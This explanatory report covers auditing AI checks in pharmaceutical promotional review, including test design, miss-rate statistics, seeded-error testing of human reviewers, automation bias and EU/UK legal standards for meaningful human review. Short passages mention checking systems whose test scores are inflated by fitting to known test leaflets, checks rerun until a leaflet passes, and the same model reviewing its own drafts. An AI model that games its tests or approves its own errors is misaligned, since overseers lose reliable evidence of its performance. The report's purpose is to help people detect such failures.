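Companies do most of the auditing of promotional review themselves. The compliance department monitors the process, often by checking a sample of approved items for breaches. Internal audit looks at it less often but more independently, because it doesn't run the process and normally reports to the board. Some internal auditors specialise in this work. According to the PMCPA, its chief executive, Alex Fell, entered the industry in an internal audit role focused on Code compliance.

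Companies also hire outside auditors. In the US, a company that settles a healthcare fraud case may have to sign a corporate integrity agreement with the government, which can require an independent organisation to review how the company approves promotional material. The accountants who audit the company's financial statements would rarely look at this material.

The PMCPA audits a company's procedures only as a sanction, and did so once in 2025. It published a webinar that year on how its audits work.

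Many internal auditors follow the Institute of Internal Auditors' Global Internal Audit Standards, which took effect in January 2025. The standards require auditors to gather relevant, reliable and sufficient information. Information is sufficient if another competent person could repeat the work and reach the same conclusion. Aithena's claim that its AI finds 95% of errors would not meet this requirement, because the company has not published the test material.

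The IIA also presumes that auditors are not objective about an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. An internal auditor who helped set up the AI tool should therefore leave the audit to a colleague.

### Could the check work, and did it run?

Auditors call any step meant to prevent or detect an error a "control". They ask whether a control is well designed, meaning it would catch the error if it worked as intended, and whether it operated. A well-designed AI check would flag the missing throat-swelling warning in the leaflet. The check operated if it ran on that leaflet before certification and used the current label, and if somebody dealt with the flag.

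Astellas UK's review process had a design problem, because staff who checked only the changed passages could not notice that the first version lacked a warning. Chiesi's signatories examined the wrong printout, which was a problem with how the process was carried out.

AI systems can record every file they read, so they can produce excellent evidence that a check was run. That evidence can make a poor check look reliable. A company might have a complete log for 10,000 leaflets and still not know whether the software can recognise a missing warning.

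The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the US. Its standard on internal control lets auditors test an automated control once and rely on it in later years, as long as they confirm that the program hasn't changed and that the company properly controls access and changes to it. This makes sense for conventional software, such as a program that compares two doses, because it gives the same result for the same doses every time. A language model's answers can vary, so one successful test is much weaker evidence.

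### What the auditor would ask for

| Evidence | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| A defined use | The company can test "compares doses in printed leaflets with the UK label", but "reviews promotional material" is too vague |
| Test material with known errors | Without it, nobody can count the errors that the AI missed |
| Results for each type of error | A good average can hide poor results on missing warnings |
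| A fixed version | The results apply only to the system the company tested, including its instructions, rules and PDF reader |
| Change control | Someone must decide whether an update needs new tests before reviewers use it |
| A log of each check | The auditor must be able to see which file the AI compared with which version of the label |
| Records of overridden flags | The AI may have been right when a reviewer dismissed its warning |
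| Independence between drafting and checking | A model may fail to recognise its own mistakes |

The amount of evidence an auditor needs depends on the consequences of an AI error. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance, proposes that companies judge this by how much a decision depends on the AI and how serious a wrong decision would be.

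In one of the FDA's examples, AI alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug that may cause a life-threatening reaction. The FDA rates this as high risk. In another, AI checks how full every vial of an injectable drug is, and staff also measure a sample from each batch. A badly filled vial could still cause serious harm, but the company relies less on the AI, so the FDA rates the risk as medium.

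Using AI to check the dose in a leaflet would probably be medium risk while an MLR reviewer also compares the dose with the label. It would become high risk if the reviewer stopped doing so, even if the software stayed the same.

FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) makes a similar distinction for companies that make medical devices. In one example, software orders and delivers manufacturing materials, and a qualified person checks them before use. The FDA does not consider this high risk, because the person should reject any wrong materials. If the software also checks the materials and no person does, the FDA considers the risk high.

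Both lower ratings assume the human check is real. If a reviewer approves whatever the AI passes, the company is relying on the AI alone and needs the stronger evidence.

The log has to identify the exact file, for instance by a digital fingerprint calculated from its contents. At Chiesi, this would have shown that somebody changed "extra fine" to capitals after approval. The log also has to record which version of the label the AI used, in case it was out of date.

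*Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (Code of Federal Regulations, 1997), usually called Part 11, contains the FDA's rules on electronic records. Where these rules apply, companies must validate their systems and keep secure, time-stamped audit trails in which later changes do not hide earlier entries. Under rules like these, a reviewer could dismiss a flag but not erase it. If AGB Pharma had used such a system and it had flagged the missing fertility warning, an auditor could have seen who dismissed the flag and why.

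Part 11 also requires each signed record to show the signer's name, the time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship. Every electronic signature must belong to one individual, so an AI system cannot sign. But someone who signs several records in one session has to enter both an ID and a password only for the first one. The record is good evidence of who signed each leaflet and when, but it does not show whether the signer read it.

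Vendors may offer an independent report, such as a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant assesses controls over areas like security. These reports don't usually measure how many wrong doses the software misses. The FDA lets device makers take account of a supplier's testing, but a drug company would still need test results on material like its own.

### Three hundred errors without a miss

Suppose the company removes required warnings from test leaflets and the AI catches every omission. The AI may be very good or just lucky. If it misses each omission independently with probability *p*, the chance that it catches all *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

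To be 95% confident, the auditor looks for the miss rate that would give a perfect score only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If the AI finds all *n* errors in a test, the 95% upper limit on its true miss rate, *p*, is the solution to (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. When *p* is small, the solution is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. An AI that finds all 30 errors in a test could therefore still have a true miss rate of about 10%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the company needs to test the AI on about 300 errors and record no misses.

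| Miss rate to rule out | Errors needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Even a system that misses only one error in 1,000 would fail this test about a quarter of the time, because it would miss at least one of the 299 errors. A company may therefore prefer the larger test that allows a miss, but it has to choose between the two before it starts. If it keeps adding errors to the test until the result looks good enough, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

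The company must repeat the test for each serious type of error. Suppose a test contains 290 wrong numbers and 10 missing warnings, and the AI finds them all. The company then has good evidence that the AI catches wrong numbers, but the AI could still overlook about a quarter of missing warnings.

For the blood-pressure leaflet, serious errors might include a wrong dose, a wrong patient group, a missing warning, a wrong trial result, a reference that doesn't support the claim, and a relative risk without the absolute figures. Testing all six against a 1% miss rate would take about 1,800 errors in total. The company could accept a higher miss rate for a missing trademark and test that with 59 errors.

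No advertising rule requires the 1% target. It is far stricter than the 30% that human reviewers missed on average in Aithena's comparison. An auditor might accept a lower standard if the company had measured its own reviewers and the AI did at least as well.

The errors also need to differ from one another. If the company deletes the same sentence from 300 copies of one leaflet, it learns little about how the check handles other medicines, layouts and wordings. Testers can base the errors on past mistakes, a method the FDA describes for testing device makers' software. The PMCPA's published cases and the company's own rejected drafts would be good sources.

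Planted errors are artificial, but finding enough real ones would take too long. In the earlier batch, 100 of the 4,000 claims were wrong. At that rate, people would have to check 12,000 claims to find 300 errors, which would take 600 hours at three minutes per claim.

If the auditor instead checks a sample of the claims that the AI passed, the result can be misleading when errors are rare. Suppose 20 of the 4,000 claims are wrong, and the AI finds 10 of them while raising 290 false alarms. The 10 errors it missed are among the 3,700 claims it passed. A random sample of 300 passed claims would contain none of these errors about 43% of the time, so the auditor could find nothing wrong even though the AI missed half the errors in the full set.

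### After the model changes

A new model could be better on average but worse at finding missing warnings, so the old test results no longer show how the system performs. The same applies to changes in the system's instructions or in the program that reads PDFs. The FDA's draft on AI calls for companies to monitor performance and repeat some or all of the testing after a change, depending on its effect.

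The next round of testing costs less because the company already has the test leaflets. But if the vendor has used them to improve the software, a good score may only show that the software has been fitted to those leaflets. The FDA expects test data to be independent of the data used to build the model. A company should withhold some of its test leaflets from the vendor and add new ones over time.

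If people act on the AI's flags, the FDA also expects the company to test the people and the AI together. In the Octozi trial, reviewers using the software found a smaller share of the errors than the software did alone, so an auditor who saw only the software's score would overestimate how many errors the review caught.

### When the same model writes and checks

The ABPI Code does not let the person who drew up a leaflet certify it. An auditor has a similar reason to worry if one language model both writes and checks the leaflet. If the model mistakes the 20 mg result for the 10 mg result when writing a claim, it may make the same mistake when checking the claim.

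The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates UK auditors, suggests in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) that firms auditing financial statements could have one model review another's work, because different models may have different abilities and biases. The FRC thinks even the same model can provide a meaningful review if it receives different instructions for the review.

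That may well be right, but the FRC gives no figures, and a test using errors planted by people would not show whether it is. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI checker finds 95 of 100 errors planted by staff, but only 70 of 100 made by the drafting model. A company that tested only the planted errors would expect to miss five of every 100 errors in the model's drafts, but would publish 30. The test should therefore include real mistakes from the company's drafting model.

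The drafting and checking tools may not be independent even if they come from different vendors, since both vendors may use the same underlying model. The tools may also rely on the same library of approved claims. If a claim in that library is wrong, the drafting tool will copy it and the checking tool will approve it.

The company also has to stop people from rerunning the check until it passes. Suppose a language model flags a particular error nine times out of ten. If a writer submits a leaflet containing that error five times without changing it, and the model's misses are independent, the leaflet has a 41% chance of passing at least once. The auditor needs a record of every run. The marketing team also should not be able to change the checker's settings the week before a launch.

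### Which of these standards are binding?

Most of these standards do not apply directly to promotional review.

| Standard | Who or what it covers | Is it binding on promotional review? |
|---|---|---|
| ABPI Code, Clause 8 | Certification of UK promotional material | Yes, but it has no test for AI |
| Code of Federal Regulations, Part 11 | Electronic records that FDA rules require, or that companies must submit to the FDA | Only for those records |
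| FDA's software guidance | Production and quality systems for medical devices | No, an analogy |
| FDA's draft on AI | AI evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs | No, an analogy |
| IIA standards | Internal auditors | No, but they govern how many of its auditors work |
| FRC's guidance on AI | UK firms that audit financial statements | No, an analogy |
| PCAOB standards | Auditors of companies listed in the US | No, an analogy |

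American companies must send the FDA their promotional material and Form FDA 2253, and Part 11 covers these submissions when they are electronic. But the advertising rules don't require MLR review, so a company's internal record of that review seems to fall outside Part 11 unless another FDA rule requires that record. A company may still choose to meet Part 11's requirements for it, because its auditors will recognise them.

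It is also arguable whether the FDA's draft on AI applies to AI checks of advertising. The draft excludes AI that only makes internal work more efficient, provided that patient safety is not affected, and a wrong dose in a leaflet could affect patient safety. However, the FDA does not mention advertising in the draft. The draft was still not final in July 2026 (FDA), and even a final version would be a recommendation.

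### What audit regulators have said

Little public evidence exists on what drug companies' own auditors would accept. The clearest statements come from regulators of financial auditing, who face a similar problem because audit firms want to use AI to read contracts and meeting minutes.

In March 2026, the FRC published what it described as the first guidance from any audit regulator on generative AI and on agentic AI, which carries out several steps with some independence (FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026)). It recommends that firms approve a tool for a particular use and consider reapproving it after a significant change. The tool doesn't need to be perfectly accurate, but a firm should tolerate fewer errors if nobody will read the original documents.

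The FRC illustrates this with two invented cases. In one, AI summarises a company's board minutes, but the auditor still has to read the minutes. The firm considers building a more complex system that might make this unnecessary, but doubts that current models would be consistent enough.

In the other case, AI reads a company's contracts and gives each a risk score. Auditors examine the high-scoring contracts in detail, but nobody reviews the AI's classification of each contract. The firm relies mainly on its earlier tests of the tool, some of which used deliberately ambiguous contracts to see whether the AI would flag them for human help.

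This second case is the closest any of these regulators comes to accepting AI without item-by-item review, but it offers only limited support for doing the same with leaflets. The AI selects contracts for people to examine, and the auditors may also test the same revenue in other ways. Auditors look for errors large enough to matter to the accounts as a whole, whereas a wrong dose in a single leaflet matters to the doctor who receives it, however accurate the company's other leaflets are.

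American audit regulators have been less specific. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025) reports that Christina Ho, then a PCAOB board member, said the board had fallen behind. She wanted clear principles for how audit firms test AI models, keep records and control quality.

Accounting Today reported that George Botic, then the PCAOB's acting chair, thought AI could improve audits but might erode auditors' scepticism and judgement. He described AI as both an opportunity and a concern in another PCAOB speech, *From One Acorn to a Thousand Forests*.

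The PCAOB has since asked the public what its priorities should be. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that dozens of replies listed AI and private equity's growing role in accounting as top priorities. Existing standards still largely govern AI in audits, according to CalCPA, an association of California accountants.

### What an auditor could accept now

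An auditor could already accept an AI system's output as evidence that a check took place. With a complete log, the auditor could conclude, for example, that the system compared a particular leaflet with a particular version of the label on 3 March and found no mismatch. To rely on that result as evidence that the leaflet was accurate, the auditor would also need to know how well the system performs in tests.

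AI can replace an MLR reviewer for a few narrow tasks. The best candidate is checking prescribing information against a human-approved list of required warnings. If the company had tested this check properly and controlled changes to it, an auditor would have good reason to accept it, because neither the ABPI Code nor American advertising law requires a person to do it before certification.

The company could sensibly start by running the AI alongside the full human review for several months, as the FRC says audit teams often do with new tools. It would learn which errors the AI and the human reviewers each missed, and could then stop the human check for one type of error at a time.

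Checking claims against trial papers is much further from acceptance, because an auditor would want far better results than those in *Beyond fabrication* before letting a company drop the human check. A test for fairness would be hard even to build, because there are no agreed answers.

A UK auditor could not accept AI in place of the signatory, however well the AI performed in tests. If the signatory saw only that the AI had passed the material, the company has not followed Clause 8 and the auditor should report a failure.

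## How can a company find out whether its human review is real, and make it so?

A company can test its reviewers by planting known mistakes in drafts, especially mistakes its AI does not flag, and counting how many the reviewers find. Ordinary logs can rule out that somebody read a leaflet but cannot confirm it. The most promising remedies are to have reviewers form a view before they see the AI's, give them fewer items to review, and hold them accountable for accuracy. The evidence for all three comes from outside medicine advertising.

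### What the law counts as a real review

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it in any particular case.

Awareness of automation bias is not enough to prevent it. The doctors in Pakistan had been trained to evaluate AI output critically, but flawed AI advice still lowered their scores. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* also argues that the Act focuses on suppliers and does too little about design and working conditions, which cause much of the bias.

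EU data protection law offers one test of whether human review is real. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made by a machine alone that significantly affect a person. A company might try to avoid the restriction by having an employee click "approve". The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), from the EU's data protection advisers at the time, addressed this tactic. According to *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*, a summary by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, rubber-stamping does not count as human involvement, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

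The UK replaced Article 22 with more permissive rules on 5 February 2026 (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*), but the new rules still depend on whether a person was meaningfully involved. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, set out five criteria for judging this in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The table applies them to the blood-pressure leaflet.

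| What the reviewer should do or have | A signatory who would fail |
|---|---|
| Assess the decision at a point where it can still change | She sees the leaflet after the printer has started |
| Be able to influence the outcome | Marketing releases leaflets she has questioned |
| Have the authority to alter the decision | She may comment, but only her manager can reject |
| Understand the system's logic and limits | She doesn't know that the AI cannot read charts |
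| Consider the relevant information | She sees a pass mark and not the leaflet |

The ICO wants reviewers to meet these criteria for every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. It also wants organisations to record how the human took part.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on automated recruitment, found that most employers believed their managers made the hiring decisions. In one case study, a manager studied the candidates the software had marked green but only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classed those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager had clicked the button. Advertising reviewers would probably make the opposite mistake, studying the claims the AI flagged and only glancing at the ones it passed.

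The EU's highest court, the CJEU, also looked at what people do with a machine's output in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA said it only provided information and its customers made the decisions, but the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that when a score plays such a "determining role", calculating it is already an automated decision.

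The ruling depends on that factual finding about the banks (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A drug company that applied the same reasoning to itself would have to find out what its reviewers do after the AI gives a verdict, because it could not rely on a procedure that gives a human the last word.

### Do these tests apply to advertising?

Using AI to review a medicine leaflet does not appear to be high-risk under the AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*, includes recruitment, credit scoring, policing and border control, but not advertising review. AI can also be high-risk as part of a regulated product. *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives machinery, toys and medical devices as examples. A program that compares a leaflet with a label is not a safety component of any of these.

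The data protection tests apply to decisions about people. Approving a leaflet is not normally such a decision, even if the leaflet quotes a cardiologist by name.

How a company monitors its reviewers could, however, bring it under the AI Act. The Act's high-risk list includes AI that evaluates workers' performance, so an AI system that scored each signatory's reading might qualify. A count of pages opened probably would not, because it involves no AI, but the company would still be handling its employees' personal data and would have to tell them what it records.

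Companies with high-risk systems also have longer to prepare, because an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

For advertisers, these tests are a voluntary standard. A company can use them to check whether a reviewer has the time, information and power to do the job, but they do not measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

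### What the records can show

Reading time is the easiest measure to collect. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and put the average for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that speed, a 1,200-word leaflet takes about five minutes, so a signatory who approved it in 40 seconds did not read it all. Longer times are harder to interpret, because a signatory who had the leaflet open for 15 minutes may have read it twice or been interrupted by a phone call.

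| Measure | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time against length | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the item | Whether a slow reviewer was reading |
| Pages opened | A page nobody looked at, such as the one with the side effects | Whether anyone read the open pages, or used a printout |
| Rate of changes requested | A sudden fall that needs explaining | Whether drafts improved or reviewers stopped reading |
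| Disagreement with the AI | Reviewers who accept even its false alarms | Whether they would notice what it missed |
| Errors found after release | Real failures that reached readers | Errors nobody has noticed |
| Seeded errors | The share of known mistakes that reviewers find | How they do on other kinds of mistake |

The ICO has treated constant agreement with a system as a warning sign since 2019. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the ICO's early view that organisations should look for reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they made a genuine assessment. Organisations should not penalise people for overriding the system.

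A reviewer's agreement with the AI is more suspicious where the AI is often wrong. In the earlier batch of 4,000 claims, the AI raised 380 flags, of which 285 were false alarms. A reviewer who accepted all 380 was plainly not judging them. The AI also passed 3,620 claims, of which only five were wrong, so even a perfect reviewer would have agreed with 99.9% of the passes. A company should therefore calculate disagreement separately for flags and passes, and should treat high agreement on passes as weak evidence either way.

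Errors found after release are the measure closest to actual harm, but few people look for them. A company can learn more by having a second reviewer examine a random sample of approved leaflets in full, without knowing the first verdict. This is expensive, and when errors are rare, the sample may contain few or none of them.

Logged activity is also easy to fake. If the company sets a minimum of five minutes per leaflet, reviewers can leave the file open while they answer emails, and software can scroll through the pages. The logs are most useful as a reason to ask questions. Once they affect bonuses, they mostly measure how well reviewers have learned to meet the logging rules.

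### Twenty seeded errors

Airports have used seeded errors for years. In a method called threat image projection, the X-ray software inserts a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag. After the screener responds, the software shows that the weapon was inserted.

A drug company has an extra complication, because its reviewers may see the AI's findings. If the AI flags 95% of the seeded errors, a reviewer who merely repeats its flags will score 95%. To measure what the human adds, the company has to use errors that the AI missed.

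To test whether reviewers catch errors that the AI misses, a company can seed copy with misses from its own tests of the AI. If the AI's sensitivity is 95%, the company would need about 400 test errors to collect 20 misses. Alternatively, it can seed errors that the AI does catch and suppress the flag, so that the reviewer sees a pass. Reviewers should know in advance that this can happen. They may find the suppressed errors easier to spot than the AI's real misses, so the company should score the two groups separately.

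Suppose a signatory reviews 20 leaflets over a quarter, each with one such error, and finds 14 of the errors, a score of 70%. Even if her ability never changes, luck will move the score from one quarter to the next. The standard exact method for a proportion gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 88%.

That range is too wide to separate a good reviewer from a poor one. A reviewer who finds 85% of these errors on average would score 14 or lower in about one of every 15 quarters, while one who finds only 55% would score 14 or higher in about one of every eight. If a manager ranked her staff by these scores, the ranking would depend partly on luck.

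The calculation also assumes that each error is a separate test. If the company plants five errors in one leaflet and the signatory never opens it, she misses all five for the same reason. The company can avoid this by planting only one error in each leaflet.

### Pooling the results

More errors narrow the interval, and a company can collect them over time or across people.

| Results combined | Errors found | 95% interval | What it describes |
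|---|---|---|---|
| One signatory, one quarter | 14 of 20 | 46–88% | Very little |
| One signatory, four quarters | 56 of 80 | 59–80% | Her average over the year |
| Five signatories, one quarter | 70 of 100 | 60–79% | The team's average |

Pooling results over a year and across the team hides changes during the year and differences between reviewers. To have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing a reviewer who catches 85% of errors from one who catches 70%, the company needs to test each on about 120 errors, which takes 18 months at 20 errors per reviewer per quarter.

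The team's combined results are probably the most useful, because managers can act on them sooner. If five signatories together find 45 of 50 wrong doses but only 15 of 50 missing warnings, the company learns that its review process often fails to catch missing warnings. It might then give every reviewer a list of required warnings, regardless of individual scores.

For individual feedback, a statistician would usually pull each person's score towards the team's average. One simple way is to add 20 imaginary errors to each reviewer's record and count 70% of them, the team's average rate, as found. A signatory who found 18 of her 20 real errors then scores (18 + 14) out of 40, or 80%, instead of 90%. The right number of imaginary errors depends on how much reviewers truly differ, which the company can estimate only after several quarters.

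A company should pool results only if the errors are of similar difficulty. If the errors were obvious spelling mistakes one quarter and subtle statistical ones the next, reviewers' performance would appear to drop sharply.

### Keeping seeded errors away from doctors

A seeded leaflet is a misleading advertisement that the company has made on purpose, so it needs a reliable way to stop anyone from using it. One safe procedure would be:

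1. A test manager outside the review team copies a draft, gives the copy its own reference number and plants one error.
2. The review software accepts the copy but will not publish it, print it or send it to an agency.
3. The reviewer examines it among her ordinary work.
4. When she submits her verdict, the software immediately tells her about the error and records the result.
5. The test manager deletes the copy, crosses it off a list, and uses the file's digital fingerprint to confirm that the version in use is the clean one.

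The clean draft still needs its own review. The company should also avoid obtaining a signed UK certificate for a leaflet it knows is wrong. In a test of signatories, the software can reveal the error after the signatory chooses to approve the leaflet but before the certificate is created.

The main drawback is the time it takes reviewers. Reviewing 20 seeded leaflets a quarter, at half an hour each, takes ten hours. That is about 8% of the quarter's certification time for a signatory who has ten hours a week for it.

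These tests may improve reviewing as well as measure it. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets. Most failed, but a short burst of practice with many targets and full feedback kept people alert when targets became rare again. A company could try this with text by having reviewers spend half an hour a month on leaflets full of known errors. But if the tests make reviewers more alert, their scores will be a poor guide to how reviewers perform at companies that don't run them.

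### Reading before the AI's verdict

If a reviewer commits to a view before seeing the AI's, the AI has less chance to influence it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people who were choosing ingredients to make meals healthier. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance on the AI, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

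*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found a drawback to having reviewers record an answer before they see the AI's. Nineteen veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and so were more likely to ignore good advice.

Reviewers who answer before they see the AI's answer can still defer to it. The dermatology physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment all answered first, and many still abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's wrong one.

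Recording a provisional answer did not lengthen the radiologists' work, but it may lengthen the review of leaflets. A radiologist looks at the X-ray either way, whereas much of the time that AI could save in advertising review comes from not reopening every source.

Suppose a reviewer needs 30 minutes to read a leaflet and check its ten sources, or 12 minutes if the AI has already matched the claims to the sources and she opens only the doubtful ones. Reviewing 20 leaflets a week would then take her ten hours without the AI's results and four hours with them. Making her check everything before she sees those results would lose the six-hour saving.

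Two versions take less of the reviewer's time. She can read the leaflet itself first and note any concerns, and only then see the AI's findings on the sources. A UK signatory has to examine the leaflet anyway, so this adds almost no time, and it protects her judgement of overall fairness, where AI is least reliable. The company can also pick one leaflet in five at random for a full check before the AI's verdict appears. The week's work then takes about 5.2 hours, and the company can regularly compare what its people and its software find.

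### When explanations make things worse

Many AI checking tools explain their verdicts, on the theory that a reviewer who sees the reasoning will notice when it is wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) by having people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions. People did better with AI help than without it, but adding explanations didn't improve their results. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

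Language models produce especially fluent explanations. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), 80 people checked factual claims using either a model's explanations or passages from a search engine. People using the explanations were faster and about as accurate overall, but they relied on the explanations too much when these were wrong. Asking the model to argue both sides reduced this over-reliance, but was not clearly better than giving people the passages.

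Sources seem to help more than explanations do. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. When the model also gave sources, people relied less on its wrong answers. But the dermatology results suggest that sources offer limited protection, because doctors usually followed the AI's wrong answer when they judged that a source supported it.

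The difference may be how much work checking takes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had people solve mazes with AI help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's route much easier than solving the maze.

For the claim of 12 mmHg, the tool should therefore open the trial paper at the results table, with the column headings visible, and prompt the reviewer to identify the dose that produced the figure. A written explanation of why the claim is supported would be quicker to read, but it would make mistakes harder to spot. Checking the table takes perhaps a minute per claim, or ten minutes for this leaflet, so a company might do it only for doses, safety statements and main trial results.

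A company should also repeat its tests some months after introducing a tool. Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that people in his experiments who used tools that gave direct answers tended to rely on them more over time, and then missed even obvious errors. He gives no figures in the article, but if he is right, a good result in the first month of a pilot is weak evidence of how well people will review in the second year.

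### Fewer items and better questions

Some direct evidence supports limiting reviewers' workload. In *The effect of faster reporting speed for imaging studies on the number of misses and interpretation errors* (Sokolovskaya, Shinde and colleagues, 2015), five radiologists read scans at their normal speed and at twice that speed. The rate of major misses rose from 10% to about 27%. The study was a small pilot, and the radiologists knew they were hurrying.

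US federal regulations already limit the workload of one kind of reviewer. A person who screens cervical smears by eye may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, and laboratories may not treat that maximum as a target. The laboratory must also set a personal limit for each screener, based on measured performance, and reassess it at least every six months.

A drug company could copy this arrangement. A signatory who has ten hours a week for review and spends half an hour on each leaflet would have a weekly limit of 20, and the software would not assign her a 21st. If 41 leaflets arrive in a week, the company has to find a second signatory or let the other 21 wait. It would notice that expense or delay right away, whereas problems caused by rushing all 41 through one person stay hidden until somebody complains.

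A company can also save reviewers' attention by splitting the work by type of judgement. Software can match doses and dates, a medical reviewer can assess the trials, and the signatory can concentrate on whether the leaflet as a whole is fair. Nobody seems to have tested this on advertising. The closest evidence comes from Claude Code, whose users rejected whole plans far more often than single commands.

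The signatory should still get the whole leaflet, not just the parts that need judgement, because machine-selected reading gave weaker results in the English cervical screening trial.

### Reasons, rotation and the right to refuse

People check automated advice more carefully if they expect to answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, ran a flight simulation in which students had an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Students held accountable for accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors from relying on the aid. Turnaround targets make reviewers accountable for speed, which would not have the same effect.

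Companies can hold reviewers accountable by asking for written reasons, but many would ask only when a reviewer disagrees with the AI, which makes agreeing easier. A better policy would also ask for reasons on a random sample of approvals, with a question that only someone who had read the leaflet could answer, such as which claim has the weakest evidence.

Reviewers can fill these boxes with stock phrases or chatbot text. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, relays a report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. So somebody has to read a few of the reasons and discuss them with the reviewers. Writing the reasons also takes time. At five minutes each, even 20 a week take 100 minutes.

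The case for rotating reviewers is weaker than its popularity suggests. EU aviation rules normally limit cabin baggage screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray images at a time. But Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested a related idea in a trial of about 1.2 million women in English breast screening. The second of two readers went through each batch in the opposite order to the first, so that the two would not be tired at the same point. This made no meaningful difference to the number of cancers found.

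Moving signatories between products might still stop them from trusting a familiar colleague's work too readily. It would also mean losing product knowledge, which companies should consider under the ABPI Code when they choose a signatory. A company could try the change on one product and compare seeded-error scores before extending it to others.

Every legal definition of real review includes the authority to refuse, but no experiment here tests it. FedScoop's opinion article *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* argues that a reviewer can satisfy a formal requirement yet lack the time or institutional support to challenge the system. NaviHealth's employees were reportedly in that position.

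A company can check whether its human review is real by looking in its own records for the last ten times a signatory refused an item. For each refusal, it can find out whether the item was changed, how long the launch was delayed, whether a manager sent the item to someone else to sign, and how the signatory's next appraisal went. If signatories refused nothing in a year of several hundred leaflets, the drafts may have been excellent, or the signatories may not have been checking them properly. Planting a few errors serious enough to justify refusal would help show which.

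## Should the signature on every item be kept, limited or replaced?

There is a good case for letting software clear a few mechanical changes, such as resizing a banner that a signatory has already certified, but a much weaker one for dropping the signature on new advertisements. Nobody has shown that software can judge whether a leaflet is fair, and making an executive accountable instead of a signatory would require better records and stronger sanctions than the industry has now.

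### Four arrangements for the same company

Suppose the company that sells the blood-pressure tablet issues 1,000 promotional items a year. The table compares four ways it could approve them in the UK.

| | Full signature | Exempt changes | System sign-off | No signatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | AI checks first, and a signatory reads every item | AI clears defined low-risk changes, and a signatory reads the rest | AI checks everything, people read samples, and a named executive answers for the system | AI approves every item, and no named person answers for it |
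| Rule that would change | None | The notes to Clause 8.1 | Clauses 8.1 and 8.5 | The certification rules, and the rule that makes a senior employee responsible for compliance |
| Who finds errors | The AI and the signatory | The AI alone for exempt changes, both for the rest | The AI, with some help from the samples | The AI, then whoever complains |
| Who judges fairness | The signatory | The signatory, on the original item | People for the sampled items, the AI for the rest | The AI, or nobody |
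| Who is liable | The company, and the signatory for a false certificate | The same | The company, and the executive if the rules allow it | The company |
| How it fails | The signatory stops reading | The exemption grows, or copies spread an error in the original | A serious error falls outside the sample | Nobody has the job of stopping a bad advertisement |

American advertising rules would allow all four because they do not require a signatory. Executives would still be subject to personal liability under the *Park* doctrine, even if no one were named.

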